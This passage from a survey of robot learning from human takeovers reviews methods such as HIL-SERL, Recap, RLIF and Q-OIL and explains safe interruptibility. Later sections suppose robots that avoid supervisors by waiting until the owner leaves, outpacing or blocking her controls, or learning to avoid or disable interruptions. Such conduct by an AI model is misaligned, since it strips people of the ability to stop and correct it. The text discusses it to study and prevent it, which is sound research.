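Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, fitting gears onto shafts and packing coffee pods into a drawer. An operator watched the robot and took over whenever it was about to fail, so together they always finished the task. After three rounds, the retrained policies, working alone, had success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on the real arm than those of the best earlier methods. The operator also had to control the robot less as the rounds went on. Giving takeovers half the total weight in training worked better than giving them a larger or smaller share, probably because too much weight leaves the policy with little variety to learn from.

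Because the recordings accumulate, the researchers also tested ways of discarding some. Discarding the attempts with the fewest takeovers worked best, apparently because the policy learned little from attempts that needed no help. On one task, the policy did as well with 15% of the recordings as with all of them, and training was twice as fast.

Only one operator worked on each task, so the results may reflect that person's skill and caution. The operator also had to watch constantly, a burden that later systems try to reduce. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), for example, uses records of past takeovers to train a program that predicts when something is about to go wrong. Such a program may miss the same kinds of problems the operator missed, since it learns from what the operator noticed.

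*ARMADA* (2025) also detects failures automatically, so that one person can look after several robots. Over two rounds of retraining, the share of human control fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. However, *ARMADA* had more room to improve because it started from a higher share. This was partly because its robots rewind their movements after a failure.

### Taking over before the mistake

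Most takeovers begin after something has gone wrong, so the recordings contain a lot of backing out and trying again. A policy that copies them may start to back out when nothing is wrong. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this with PHIL (proactive human-in-the-loop). The operator wears a headset that shows the gripper's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds, drawn in the room. The policy updates the path every half second. If the path leads towards a mistake, the operator takes over before the robot makes it.

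While the operator drives, the policy keeps making plans that the robot doesn't carry out. The system pairs each plan with what the robot actually did over the same 1.5 seconds. Both start from the same position, so the pair shows what the robot would have done and what the person preferred.

If an operator takes over for two seconds, starting just as a new plan appears, the takeover covers four plans. The operator returns control when the latest plan looks right, so the system treats that plan as approved and makes pairs only from the other three. The last pair includes half a second of the robot's own movement after the operator let go.

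For each pair, training reduces

−log σ(β(ℓ(rejected) − ℓ(preferred))),

where ℓ measures how badly a movement fits the policy, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is the noisily rational formula for a choice between two options, with β multiplying instead of dividing. If β = 1 and the policy fits the rejected movement better by 0.3, the penalty is 0.85. If training reverses that gap, the penalty falls to 0.55. The policy also keeps training on the original demonstrations, so that it doesn't forget the task.

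Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on a real robot arm with four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot and putting a lemon in a drawer. Each policy learned from five attempts with takeovers. With a diffusion policy, PHIL's average success rate was 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for human-gated DAgger. With a pretrained VLA, tested on three of the tasks, the averages were 76.9% for PHIL and 57.8% for human-gated DAgger. On the lemon task, the VLA almost never succeeded before the corrections, and PHIL raised its success rate to between 92% and 100%.

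These comparisons change both the data and the training method, because human-gated DAgger learned from ordinary takeovers, without the headset. The researchers therefore tested each combination of the two on the diffusion policies with the fewest demonstrations. The "mixed" data came from two attempts with the headset and three without.

| Task | Copying, ordinary takeovers | Copying, early takeovers | Copying, mixed | Preference, ordinary takeovers | Preference, early takeovers | Preference, mixed |
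|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 56% | 56% | 60% | 48% | 56% | 16% |
| Towel | 48% | 40% | 52% | 36% | 68% | 20% |
| Carrot | 24% | 28% | 36% | 24% | 52% | 0% |
| Lemon | 20% | 36% | 60% | 16% | 40% | 12% |
| Average | 37% | 40% | 52% | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Neither part of PHIL helped much alone. Early takeovers barely improved copying, and preference training on ordinary takeovers did worse than copying them. Together the two parts reached 54%, but plain copying of the mixed data reached 52%. Each single-task figure comes from 25 attempts, so the two methods performed about equally well here. Copying may work well on the mixed data because the robot sees both how to recover from trouble, in the ordinary takeovers, and how to avoid it, in the early ones.

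Preference training on the same mixed data fell to 12%, and the researchers don't explain why. This is a practical weakness because an operator with a headset will still notice some mistakes only after they have happened, which will make the data mixed.

Early takeovers had a clearer effect on how the robot moved. Jiang and colleagues counted unnecessary recoveries, such as backing away from an object when nothing had gone wrong. In 120 successful attempts, policies that copied ordinary takeovers made 214 unnecessary recoveries, compared with 21 for policies that copied early takeovers.

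PHIL has a similar problem with silence. It treats every plan shown while the operator holds the controls as rejected, except the last, which it treats as approved. An operator who keeps driving for a moment out of habit will mark good plans as bad, and one who lets go because their arm is tired will approve whatever plan is showing.

### A repair without its reason

All these methods train a robot to act as a person did in situations that look like the ones where she stepped in. This may be enough for fitting gears, because a jammed gear is a failure of skill and everyone agrees on what the robot should have done.

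When the owner takes over to steer the robot's cup of coffee around her laptop, she may be correcting the robot's goal. As with a demonstration, the policy learns to copy her detour but doesn't learn her reason for it. Whether the robot makes the same detour when it carries a dry sponge, or when the laptop is replaced by a tablet, depends on how similar the new images look to the ones the policy was trained on.

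Expert Intervention Learning comes closest to representing why a person took over. On the model car, Q was a weighted sum of features, so a takeover near a wall could teach the car that being close to obstacles is bad. But it could learn only about features on its list, the same limit as in learning from a push. PHIL's pairs narrow down the possible reasons because they include the movement the person rejected as well as the one she chose. The two movements may still differ in speed, height and route at once, so her reason may remain unclear.

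Asking people for their reasons can help a good deal. In the simulated mug task described earlier, rules built from people's written reasons worked far better than retraining the policy on takeovers.

These methods also train the robot to copy how a person drives it, although people often drive robots badly. A robot that combines takeovers with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) can become better at the task than the person who corrected it, but it needs some measure of success besides that person's movements.

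Varied takeovers can partly make up for the lack of a stated reason. If the owner steps in whenever the arm carries a drink near electronics, and never when it carries a sponge, a large enough network could learn the difference from the images alone. But she might have to take over separately for the cup, the kettle and the watering can, whereas one sentence about liquids would have covered all three.

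## Combining corrections with trial and error

A policy that copies takeovers can do little better than the person controlling the robot. Suppose the owner needs ten seconds to bring the cup to her seat by teleoperation, because she can't feel what the gripper is touching and keeps stopping to check her aim. A policy that copied her perfectly would make the same pauses and also take ten seconds.

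Reinforcement learning removes this limit because it scores outcomes instead of movements. The robot tries things, receives a reward when it succeeds, and does more of whatever led to the reward. If a quicker movement also works, the robot can adopt it even though nobody demonstrated it.

The hard part of trial and error is getting the first success. If a task takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, a robot that chooses at random will succeed about once in a million attempts, and it may break something along the way. A person who takes over at the right moments can prevent damage and lead the robot to an early success.

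### Practising with a person beside the robot

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system called HIL-SERL, which *Science Robotics* published in 2025. Training on a new task goes like this:

1. An operator records about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images. Its verdict is the reward: 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
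2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises. The operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or heads for a situation it can't recover from, then lets go.
4. A computer keeps updating the policy while the robot practises.

The computer learns a function Q(s, a), which predicts how much reward will follow from action a in situation s. (Here a high Q is good, whereas in Expert Intervention Learning Q was a cost.) Training pulls Q(s, a) towards

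r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is what the current policy would do there, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. The policy then shifts towards actions with a higher Q.

The discount trains the robot to finish sooner, because a later success is worth less. Policies that copied people took 9.6 seconds on average, and HIL-SERL took 5.4 seconds. With γ = 0.99 and ten actions a second, a success after 9.6 seconds is worth 0.38 at the start, and a success after 5.4 seconds is worth 0.58.

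Corrections enter the training data twice. One store holds the demonstrations and the takeovers, and a second holds everything that happened during practice, including the same takeovers. Each training batch draws half its examples from each store. Suppose the first store has 3,000 steps of demonstration and 1,000 of takeover, and the second has 20,000 steps in all. Training then uses each takeover step six times as often as a step the robot took by itself.

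The operator steps in often at first and less as the robot improves. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against repeatedly guiding the robot all the way to success, because the Q estimates then become too high and training can become unstable. Short, specific corrections worked better.

For most tasks, they compared the result with human-gated DAgger, using the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers:

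| Task | Training time | Success, copying | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, copying | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
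| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

Across all 12 tasks, the copying policies succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, and HIL-SERL succeeded every time. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so HIL-SERL's true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. Each policy was also trained for only one task, with starting positions drawn from a limited area.

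Corrections mattered most on the harder tasks. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks the researchers tested this way. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, its success rate was 48% on the memory card task, 0% on the dashboard task, and 100% on flipping an object in a pan, which is too quick for a person to help much.

### What the reward leaves out

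In HIL-SERL, takeovers help the robot succeed sooner, but the classifier alone defines success. This works well for inserting a memory card, which is either in its slot or not, but less well for the coffee robot.

Suppose the classifier checks whether the cup has reached the owner's seat. The straight route over the laptop takes five seconds and the detour takes seven, so with the numbers above, the straight route is worth 0.61 and the detour 0.49. If the owner takes control ten times to steer the cup around her laptop, the robot will learn from those recordings that the detour works. But once it has tried the straight route often enough, it will prefer that route, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the cup passes over the laptop.

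The feature that lets a robot overcome its corrector's clumsiness therefore also lets it disregard her preferences. The algorithm treats an accidental pause and a deliberate detour the same way, since both only delay the reward. A designer could add the laptop to the classifier, but would then again have to list everything the command left out.

### Recap: labelling good and bad actions

HIL-SERL trains a small network from scratch for each task. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.7, wanted to improve a large VLA in a similar way. *π\*0.6*, a 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems paper by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, describes the method, called Recap.

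Recap first trains a value function, a network that predicts from the camera images and the instruction how the attempt will go. An attempt loses 1 point for every step and many more if it fails. For an attempt that is going well, the value is therefore minus the number of steps left.

From this the method works out each action's *advantage*, which measures whether things went better than expected over the next 50 steps, or one second:

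advantage = rewards over the 50 steps + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 steps to go. If it predicts 930 a second (50 steps) later, the advantage is −50 − 930 + 1,000 = 20, so the robot gained time. If it predicts 980, the advantage is −30, so the robot lost time.

A value function helps trace a failure to its cause. Physical Intelligence's announcement, also titled *π\*0.6* (2025), describes a robot that struggles to fit the filter holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle. An operator will probably take over at the machine, where the trouble is visible, but a good value function should already drop at the bad grasp.

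Recap then uses the advantages to improve the policy. It labels each action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise, and trains the VLA to predict actions with this text label as part of its input. The VLA thus learns what both good and bad actions look like. In use, it always receives the positive label. Recap keeps the robot's mistakes in the training data with a negative label, whereas Sirius deletes them.

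The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own actions count as positive. For folding T-shirts, which the robot did reliably but slowly, they counted only about 10% as positive, which favoured the fastest movements.

Recap labels everything the operator does during a takeover as positive, whatever the value function predicts. The researchers concede that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over disrupts the robot's movement. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself, and let it refine the details through practice.

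For the coffee robot, this rule would preserve the owner's detour better than HIL-SERL does, because it always labels her steering as positive. But the straight route is quicker, so the value function would probably label many of the robot's trips over the laptop as positive too. The VLA would then have examples of both routes with the same label.

### How much came from corrections

The researchers tested Recap on coffee, laundry and cardboard boxes. They compared each final policy with one that had learned the task from demonstrations but hadn't yet practised it. An earlier version of the paper, *π\*0.6* (2025), gives the number of attempts:

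| Task | Attempts without takeovers | Attempts with takeovers | Successes per hour | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double espresso | 414 | 429 | More than doubled | Failures fell by about half, success above 90% |
| Laundry of 11 kinds, tested on button-up shirts | 450 | 287 | More than doubled | Failures fell by about half, success below 90% |
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round | None | Rose by 50% over two rounds | Above 90% after one round |
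| Boxes | 600 per round | 360 per round | Fell at first, then doubled in the second round | About 90% for folding and labelling |

One robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. Training takes a lot of computing, with each round averaging about 200 hours on a high-end processor.

The T-shirt result shows that practice alone can improve a policy that already works fairly well. The researchers used no takeovers there because the robot had become nearly as fast as the operators, which made it hard to correct. Speed limits teaching by takeover in general, because a person has to notice a mistake and react before the robot has moved on.

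The evidence on corrections is less clear. The researchers also trained a version using only demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's own attempts, and it did worse. But they ran this test on T-shirts and shorts, and their account of the main experiment mentions no corrections for that task, so it is hard to tell how many corrections this version had. They say that the relative value of corrections and practice depends on the task, and that using both generally worked best. They don't report results for an espresso or box policy trained without corrections, which would show how much the corrections contributed.

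Another experiment focused on one mistake, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. The paper presents this as learning without corrections, but the appendix of the earlier version also lists 658 attempts with corrections for this test.

Even when nobody took over, human raters shaped the robot's behaviour by judging every attempt against several standards, such as the quality of the fold. Their judgments set the reward. A rater who marks a shirt with its collar down as a failure is correcting the robot after the attempt. This is slower than taking over, but it changes the goal the robot practises towards, which a takeover in HIL-SERL doesn't do.

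### Trusting the consistent part of a correction

Recap treats everything a person does during a takeover as good. But a person guiding a charger into a socket may line it up sideways the same way every time, while her elbow angle varies for no reason. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has the robot learn which parts of a correction are consistent and follow only those parts closely.

BEE leaves the VLA unchanged. The VLA proposes a short movement, and a small extra policy adjusts it. Whenever a person takes over, the system stores the VLA's proposal and what the person did instead. A second network learns from these pairs to predict how a person would correct a given proposal and how much such corrections vary in each dimension, such as one joint of the arm.

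Practice then raises the predicted reward, but the adjusted movement must stay close to the predicted correction. The system measures the distance as

ρ = average over dimensions of ((robot's action − predicted human action) / σ)²,

where σ is the predicted spread of the corrections in that dimension, and training tries to keep ρ below a fixed limit. Suppose people's corrections have a spread of 1 degree at one joint and 3 degrees at another. If the robot departs from the predicted correction by 3 degrees at both, the first joint adds 9 to the sum and the second adds 1. The robot is therefore much freer to experiment with the second joint. When the researchers measured real corrections for plugging in a phone charger, the spread did vary about threefold between joints.

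They compared BEE with two other ways of improving the same VLA. RLT also practises with takeovers, but doesn't check how consistent they are. DSRL searches for better starting noise and can't use takeovers. Each method had about 20 recorded attempts with corrections, then 70 practice attempts on the real tasks or 25 on the simulated one.

| Task | VLA before practice | DSRL | RLT | BEE | Share of practice a person drove, RLT | Share of practice a person drove, BEE |
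|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a charger | 90% | 93% | 58% | 100% | 23% | 12% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 13% | 22% | 85% | 62% | 17% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 32% | 73% | 90% | 85% | 65% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 30% | 77% | 90% | 26% | 27% |

Each success rate comes from 60 attempts. The rates for the charger and the cloth cover only the final, delicate part of the task. RLT reached about 97% on the charger with roughly three times as much practice, so part of BEE's advantage is that it learns faster.

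On the snack packet task, a version of BEE that treated all dimensions alike did much worse than the full method, and a version that trained the policy directly on the raw corrections did even worse. On the charger task, treating all dimensions alike made no difference to success, probably because the VLA was already good at that task.

Consistency is an imperfect sign of what the person meant. If the owner always tips the cup slightly while steering it away from the laptop, because of how the control device sits in her hand, BEE will treat the tilt as something to preserve. If she sometimes goes left around the laptop and sometimes right, the large spread could make the system relax the dimension she cares about. Zhao and colleagues also note that the predicted spread is less reliable where corrections are rare, and they leave corrections from several operators to future work.

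### Clumsy takeovers on a humanoid

Taking over a humanoid robot is harder than steering a robot arm. In *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and several universities, an operator controls a humanoid's whole body and both hands through motion capture while watching through a headset. The robot first pauses so that the operator can match its pose, but the match is never perfect. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull a hand back or take time to adjust to the robot's position.

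The researchers therefore divide each recording into three stages: the robot's own attempt, the operator's adaptation, and the recovery that finishes the task. They subtract 1 point for each step, as in Recap, and 500 points at the end of the adaptation. The 500-point penalty gives low values to the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling, which come before it, but not to the recovery, which comes after.

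A second change makes the value function optimistic. An ordinary value function predicts the average outcome, so clumsy recordings lower the value of a situation from which a good recovery is possible. ROVE weights better-than-predicted outcomes more heavily than worse-than-predicted ones. Suppose half the recordings from some situation finish in 100 steps and half in 300. The ordinary value is −200. If better outcomes get nine times the weight, the value is −120, closer to what a competent recovery achieves.

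The value function also learns from videos of people doing the task with their own hands, which include many recoveries the robot has never attempted. The policy then trains on labelled actions much as in Recap, except that an operator's actions get a positive label only if they score well.

Over three rounds, success at wiping writing off a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80%, and at putting bread in a toaster from 57% to 87%. Policies trained by human-gated DAgger on the same kind of takeovers moved hesitantly and did worse than the policy that had learned only from demonstrations. This is the clearest example here of a robot learning the faults of the person correcting it.

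Where the penalty falls may also matter. In one test on the whiteboard, the success rate was 65% with the penalty at the end of the adaptation and 50% with it at the start of the takeover. With 20 attempts per test, that is a difference of only three attempts, which could be due to chance.

### Counting a takeover as a penalty

All of these systems need someone to define success. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) removes this need by using human takeovers as the reward signal. The robot gets −1 for the step just before a person takes over and 0 for every other step, so it learns to act in ways that lead to fewer takeovers.

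People can often spot a mistake more easily than they can fix it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has recognized the danger correctly, but hard braking is a poor example for the car to copy. If the car instead treats the intervention as a penalty, it can learn by trial and error to avoid getting so close.

The researchers assume that the person is likely to take over when her own action would be better than the robot's by more than some margin δ, and unlikely to otherwise. In simulation, they varied how well the person drove but let her judge the robot by a separate standard. A score of 100 matches a reference expert:

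| Task | Skill of the simulated person | Human-gated DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with takeovers at random moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 90 | 73 | 88 | 43 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Walking on two legs | about 110 | 54 | 109 | 107 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |

The robot learned to walk about five times better than a poor driver could make it walk, provided she judged well when to take over. When she took over at random, it learned almost nothing beyond her level, so most of the information came from the timing of the takeovers. Performance also fell when the researchers made her judgement worse.

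They then tested the method with a human operator and a real arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole every time after six rounds of practice, or about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth 95% of the time after seven rounds.

A theorem in the paper expresses the same idea. Both DAgger and RLIF have a guaranteed limit on how far the robot falls short of the best policy. For DAgger, the limit includes the person's own shortfall as a driver. For RLIF, it includes the smaller of that shortfall and the shortfall of the standard she judges by. If the best policy is worth 10, her standard 9 and her driving 6, this part of the limit is 4 for DAgger and 1 for RLIF. Both limits also include the same second term, which grows with δ, because she lets small mistakes pass.

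Unlike HIL-SERL, this method could teach the coffee robot to keep away from the laptop. Every time the robot passes over the keyboard, a person takes over and the robot receives a penalty. It gets no competing reward for speed.

### Avoiding the takeover instead of the mistake

A robot that minimizes takeovers isn't necessarily doing what its owner wants. Suppose she takes over 88% of the time when she sees the arm heading for her laptop, and 5% of the time by mistake when it takes the detour. At one point per takeover, the robot loses an average of 0.88 points on the straight route and 0.05 on the detour. But it loses nothing on the straight route if it waits until she has left the room. It could also avoid takeovers by moving too fast for her to react or by blocking the signal from her control device. Standing still loses nothing either, unless she takes over to hurry it along.

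Expert Intervention Learning has the same weakness in principle, since it also trains the robot to avoid whatever precedes a takeover. ROVE has it too, because its 500-point penalty applies only to attempts that an operator had to rescue or that failed outright. None of these papers reports a robot avoiding its supervisor, and an arm bolted to a bench has few ways to do so. The risk grows as robots become able to notice and do more. A household robot that can see whether anyone is in the kitchen has the information it needs to behave differently when it is alone.

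The off-switch game avoided this problem because the robot's goal was to do what its owner wanted, and it treated her decision about switching it off as information about what she wanted. RLIF instead trains the robot to avoid interventions, so the person's decision to intervene defines the goal.

### Safe interruptibility

The same problem can arise in ordinary reinforcement learning, without any explicit penalty. If stopping a robot prevents it from earning reward, the robot may learn to avoid being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how to build a learner that neither prevents interruptions nor seeks them.

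An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the policy that would be best in a world without interruptions. In the formal setting, a person's instructions replace the agent's choice with some probability θ whenever the situation calls for it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends safe interruptibility to groups of agents, explains that θ must stay below 1 during learning so that the agent sometimes finds out what happens without the interruption. θ must also approach 1 over time so that the agent eventually responds to every interruption.

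Whether a learner passes this test can depend on one detail of its update rule. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate an action's worth from the reward plus the worth of what comes next:

- Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation.
- Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually took next, even if a person forced it.

Suppose the coffee robot can go through the living room, which is worth 10 if nobody interferes, or through the hall, which is worth 7. On half of its trips through the living room, its owner turns it back, and the trip is worth 0. Sarsa averages these outcomes and values the living room at 5, so the robot learns to use the hall, where she can't turn it back. Q-learning values the living room at 10, because carrying on would have been worth 10, so the robot keeps going that way and lets her turn it back. Orseau and Armstrong prove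 that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They extend the result to idealized agents that no real computer could run.

HIL-SERL has the right general form for this. The operator's action replaces the robot's, the computer records the action the arm carried out, and the update for Q uses what the policy would do next, not what the operator did. But HIL-SERL relies on neural networks and limited practice, whereas the proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep exploring and describes what it learns in the long run. Recap is further from this form, because its value function averages over everything that happened in the recordings, including what the operator did.

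The result also depends on how the person interrupts. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds for learning agents, includes one where the agent must cross a square that, half the time, freezes it for the rest of the attempt. The agent can prevent this by pressing a button off the direct path. The interruption here makes the agent's action fail instead of replacing it with another. If the owner holds the coffee robot in place, the robot finds that carrying on works only half the time, and even Q-learning then values the living room at 5. A robot that can't distinguish being stopped by a person from being stuck to the floor has a reason to find a way round.

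Even when safe interruptibility works, the robot learns nothing from being interrupted. The Q-learning robot will keep going through the living room, and its owner will have to turn it back every day, although she may have a good reason for wanting it elsewhere. An arm that treats pushes as disturbances has the same limitation. Safe interruptibility protects the owner's ability to stop the robot by preventing it from learning from stops, whereas under RLIF it does learn from them, so it can learn to avoid being stopped. In *Interruptibility* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes interruptibility as only one part of making an advanced agent corrigible.

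*Parenting* (2019) instead trains an agent in similar test worlds by having a person compare short clips of its behaviour and pick the better one. The agent gets no separate reward for reaching the goal, so it loses nothing when somebody ends an attempt early. A sensible person also wouldn't prefer a clip in which it presses the button that disables the interruption. After 50 comparisons, the agent didn't press the button in any of 100 trials. In another test, the agent trained with a supervisor present and then acted without one. It behaved just as well in 96 of 100 trials and ran into a wall in the other four.

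These grids have only a few squares, so a person can see everything the agent does. The owner of a kitchen robot could give it a low rating for turning away from her outstretched hand, but only if she recognized what it was doing. If it instead did its riskier errands while she was at work, a clip of each errand might look fine.

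## How people correct robots

Every method of learning from correction makes an assumption about the person correcting the robot. For example, RLIF assumes that the person takes over when their own action would be clearly better than the robot's, and human-gated DAgger assumes that whatever the person does next is right and copies it. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) compared such assumptions with recordings of real people.

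Eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks by HIL-SERL. They watched it from two camera angles and took over with a 3D mouse when it was failing or making no progress. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them. To judge these steps, the researchers trained a separate expert policy for each task and a value function that estimates how close any situation is to success.

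### Stepping in when progress stalls

People gave the robot some time and took over when it stopped making progress, rather than when it took a bad action. By the expert's value function, the robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the value had levelled off or fallen.

A simple model based on stalled progress predicted 61% of the moments when people intervened in held-out recordings, compared with 45% for a model based on bad actions. Both gave many false alarms, and only 17.5% of the progress model's predictions were right, so most of what makes people intervene is still unexplained. *Model-based Intervention Learning*, or *MILE* (2025), adds three likely factors: how much harm a person expects, how much effort stepping in takes, and what the person thinks the robot is about to do. For example, someone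 may grab the robot's arm because they wrongly expect it to break a jar.

The choice of model for how people correct robots affects research as well as the robots themselves, since researchers first test most methods on simulated people. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods by how well they did with four real supervisors. The ranking was the same with a simulated supervisor that reacted to stalled progress, but not with one that reacted to bad actions.

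### Scoring a correction

The value function also allows a comparison between the person's action and the one the robot would have taken. In these tasks, the value of an action is roughly γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor and n is the number of steps to success if the expert policy does everything afterwards. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the arm has stopped beside a can:

| Action | Steps to success afterwards | Value |
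|---|---|---|
| The expert policy's | 20 | 0.82 |
| The person's | 40 | 0.67 |
| The robot's | 50 | 0.61 |

The person's action is better than the robot's here, but it leads to success only half as fast as the expert's, so it scores 40 / 20 = 2. In the study, corrections had an average score of 3.16, and complete demonstrations by people scored 1.91. Depending on the participant, the person's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Measured from start to finish, 83% of takeovers made slower progress than the expert would have, and 30% left the robot further from success than when they began.

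Some of this comes from differences in strategy. If the expert policy always grasps the can from the left, a person who goes around to the right loses value even though her plan would work. The researchers found a similar difference between people's corrections and the policies the robot finally learned.

The value function also measures only progress towards finishing the task. An owner who steers her coffee around the laptop would score badly because the detour takes longer. So although the study is good evidence that people are clumsy at driving robots, it provides almost no evidence about how well their corrections express what they want.

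### Treating a correction as a hint

Q-OIL, the learning method in the same paper, gives the robot a small bonus for each step that a person controls. The bonus makes the robot try similar movements, and the robot learns from the task reward whether they were any good.

A simple bonus would backfire, because it would also raise the value of the steps before it. If a takeover step earns a bonus of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the step before it gains 0.099 in value and the one before that gains 0.098. The robot was getting stuck in those earlier steps, so it would learn that getting stuck leads to reward. RLIF has the opposite problem, because its penalty for takeovers could teach the robot to avoid its supervisor.

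Q-OIL prevents this by learning two value functions. A plain one uses only the task reward. An optimistic one adds the bonus to the current step but takes the value of the next situation from the plain one:

optimistic value = task reward + bonus + γ × plain value of what follows

The policy follows the optimistic value, so in principle only the corrected steps become more attractive, though a neural network will still spread some of the bonus to similar-looking situations. Training also weakly pushes the policy to copy the corrections directly. As the robot needs less help, takeovers make up a smaller share of its data and the bonus fades.

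With four real supervisors and two simulated tasks, Q-OIL had the highest success rate of the methods tested. The researchers also used it to improve a VLA that controls two arms. After training with Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in half of its test attempts. With the best rival method, it never succeeded. The supervisor controlled the robot for 18% of the training steps with Q-OIL and 25% with the rival. In simulations with a flawless corrector, human-gated DAgger was competitive, but Q-OIL stayed ahead as the corrections got worse.

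Like HIL-SERL, Q-OIL would still be a poor way to teach the detour around the laptop, because the task reward mostly determines the route once the bonus has faded.

### Late takeovers

People who wait for progress to stall step in late. A driver who grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree shows it how to avoid the tree, but not how to stay on the road. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured how such delays affect learning. They used a simulated humanoid and a computer expert, varied how long the expert waited before intervening, and gave human-gated DAgger the same amount of expert data each time. The learned policy scored 4,165 points with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones.

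The researchers then had people supervise simulated cars, and the delays appeared without prompting. Sometimes the supervisor didn't react in time, and sometimes they saw the mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. In some cases they took control too late to prevent the crash.

Zhu and colleagues address this by asking the person how late she stepped in. After each takeover, or once all the driving is over, she picks one of four levels, from a minor mistake to a crash that she couldn't prevent. The robot uses these ratings to compare stretches of driving. A stretch that she let reach a critical state before stepping in must have been worse than any stretch she left alone while she was equally or less tolerant. The robot learns a penalty for each action from many such comparisons, and trains its policy to keep the penalty low as well as to copy her.

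On a simulated highway, cars trained this way crashed or left the road in 34% of attempts, compared with 85% for human-gated DAgger. Expert Intervention Learning failed in every attempt because it treats a lack of takeovers as approval, so it counted bad driving as good when the supervisor was slow to take over. The method depended on reasonably honest ratings. When the researchers replaced them with the level of patience they had asked for beforehand, the failure rate rose to 58%. The method's lead was also much smaller at a roundabout and a junction.

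### Needless takeovers and sudden jumps

Late correction isn't peculiar to driving. Wang and colleagues' 120 participants, who corrected a real arm as it dropped shapes into holes, often waited until the movement was nearly over. The earliest corrections, which were too rare to analyse, made up only 6.5% of the data. Each participant had a reason to pay attention, because the researchers promised a bonus for successful placements and said that the robot was learning from the corrections. (It was actually following a fixed plan, and everyone received the full bonus.)

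People also sometimes correct robots unnecessarily. Wang and colleagues found this in earlier work, and found that people stepped in sooner when the robot seemed more competent. This appears to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' assumption that supervisors grow more patient as a robot improves. But placing a shape takes seconds and is easy to correct, so the people in Wang and colleagues' study may have had less reason to trust the robot than they would over a long drive. Whatever the reason, a robot that takes every correction as proof of a mistake will unlearn good behaviour. Kelly and colleagues argued that drivers can also overcorrect during a takeover, when they feel that the car is responding late.

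The handover itself can add unintended movements to the recording. If the robot's hand is open and palm down when its operator takes over, but her own hand is half closed and tilted, the robot's hand jerks to match hers. *ROVE* cites an experiment in which such mismatches caused abrupt jumps in the robot's gestures and worse behaviour after the takeover. One way to prevent mismatches is to give the supervisor a second pair of arms that move along with the robot's, as Teegavarapu and colleagues did for the bottle task. These arms are already in the right position when the supervisor takes hold of them.

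### The strain of watching

Direct measurements of fatigue are hard to find. Wang and colleagues' sessions lasted an hour, so we can learn little from them about how well people correct robots at the end of a working day. The best evidence on workload comes from *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), in which ten people looked after three simulated robots at once. Each robot had to thread a ring over a peg.

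In one condition, participants watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to take over. In the others, the robots asked for help, and participants played a memory card game between requests. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are older methods in which a robot asks for help when it predicts that a person would act very differently from the robot.

| Method | Who decides | Takeovers | Rings threaded | Card pairs found |
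|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-gated DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
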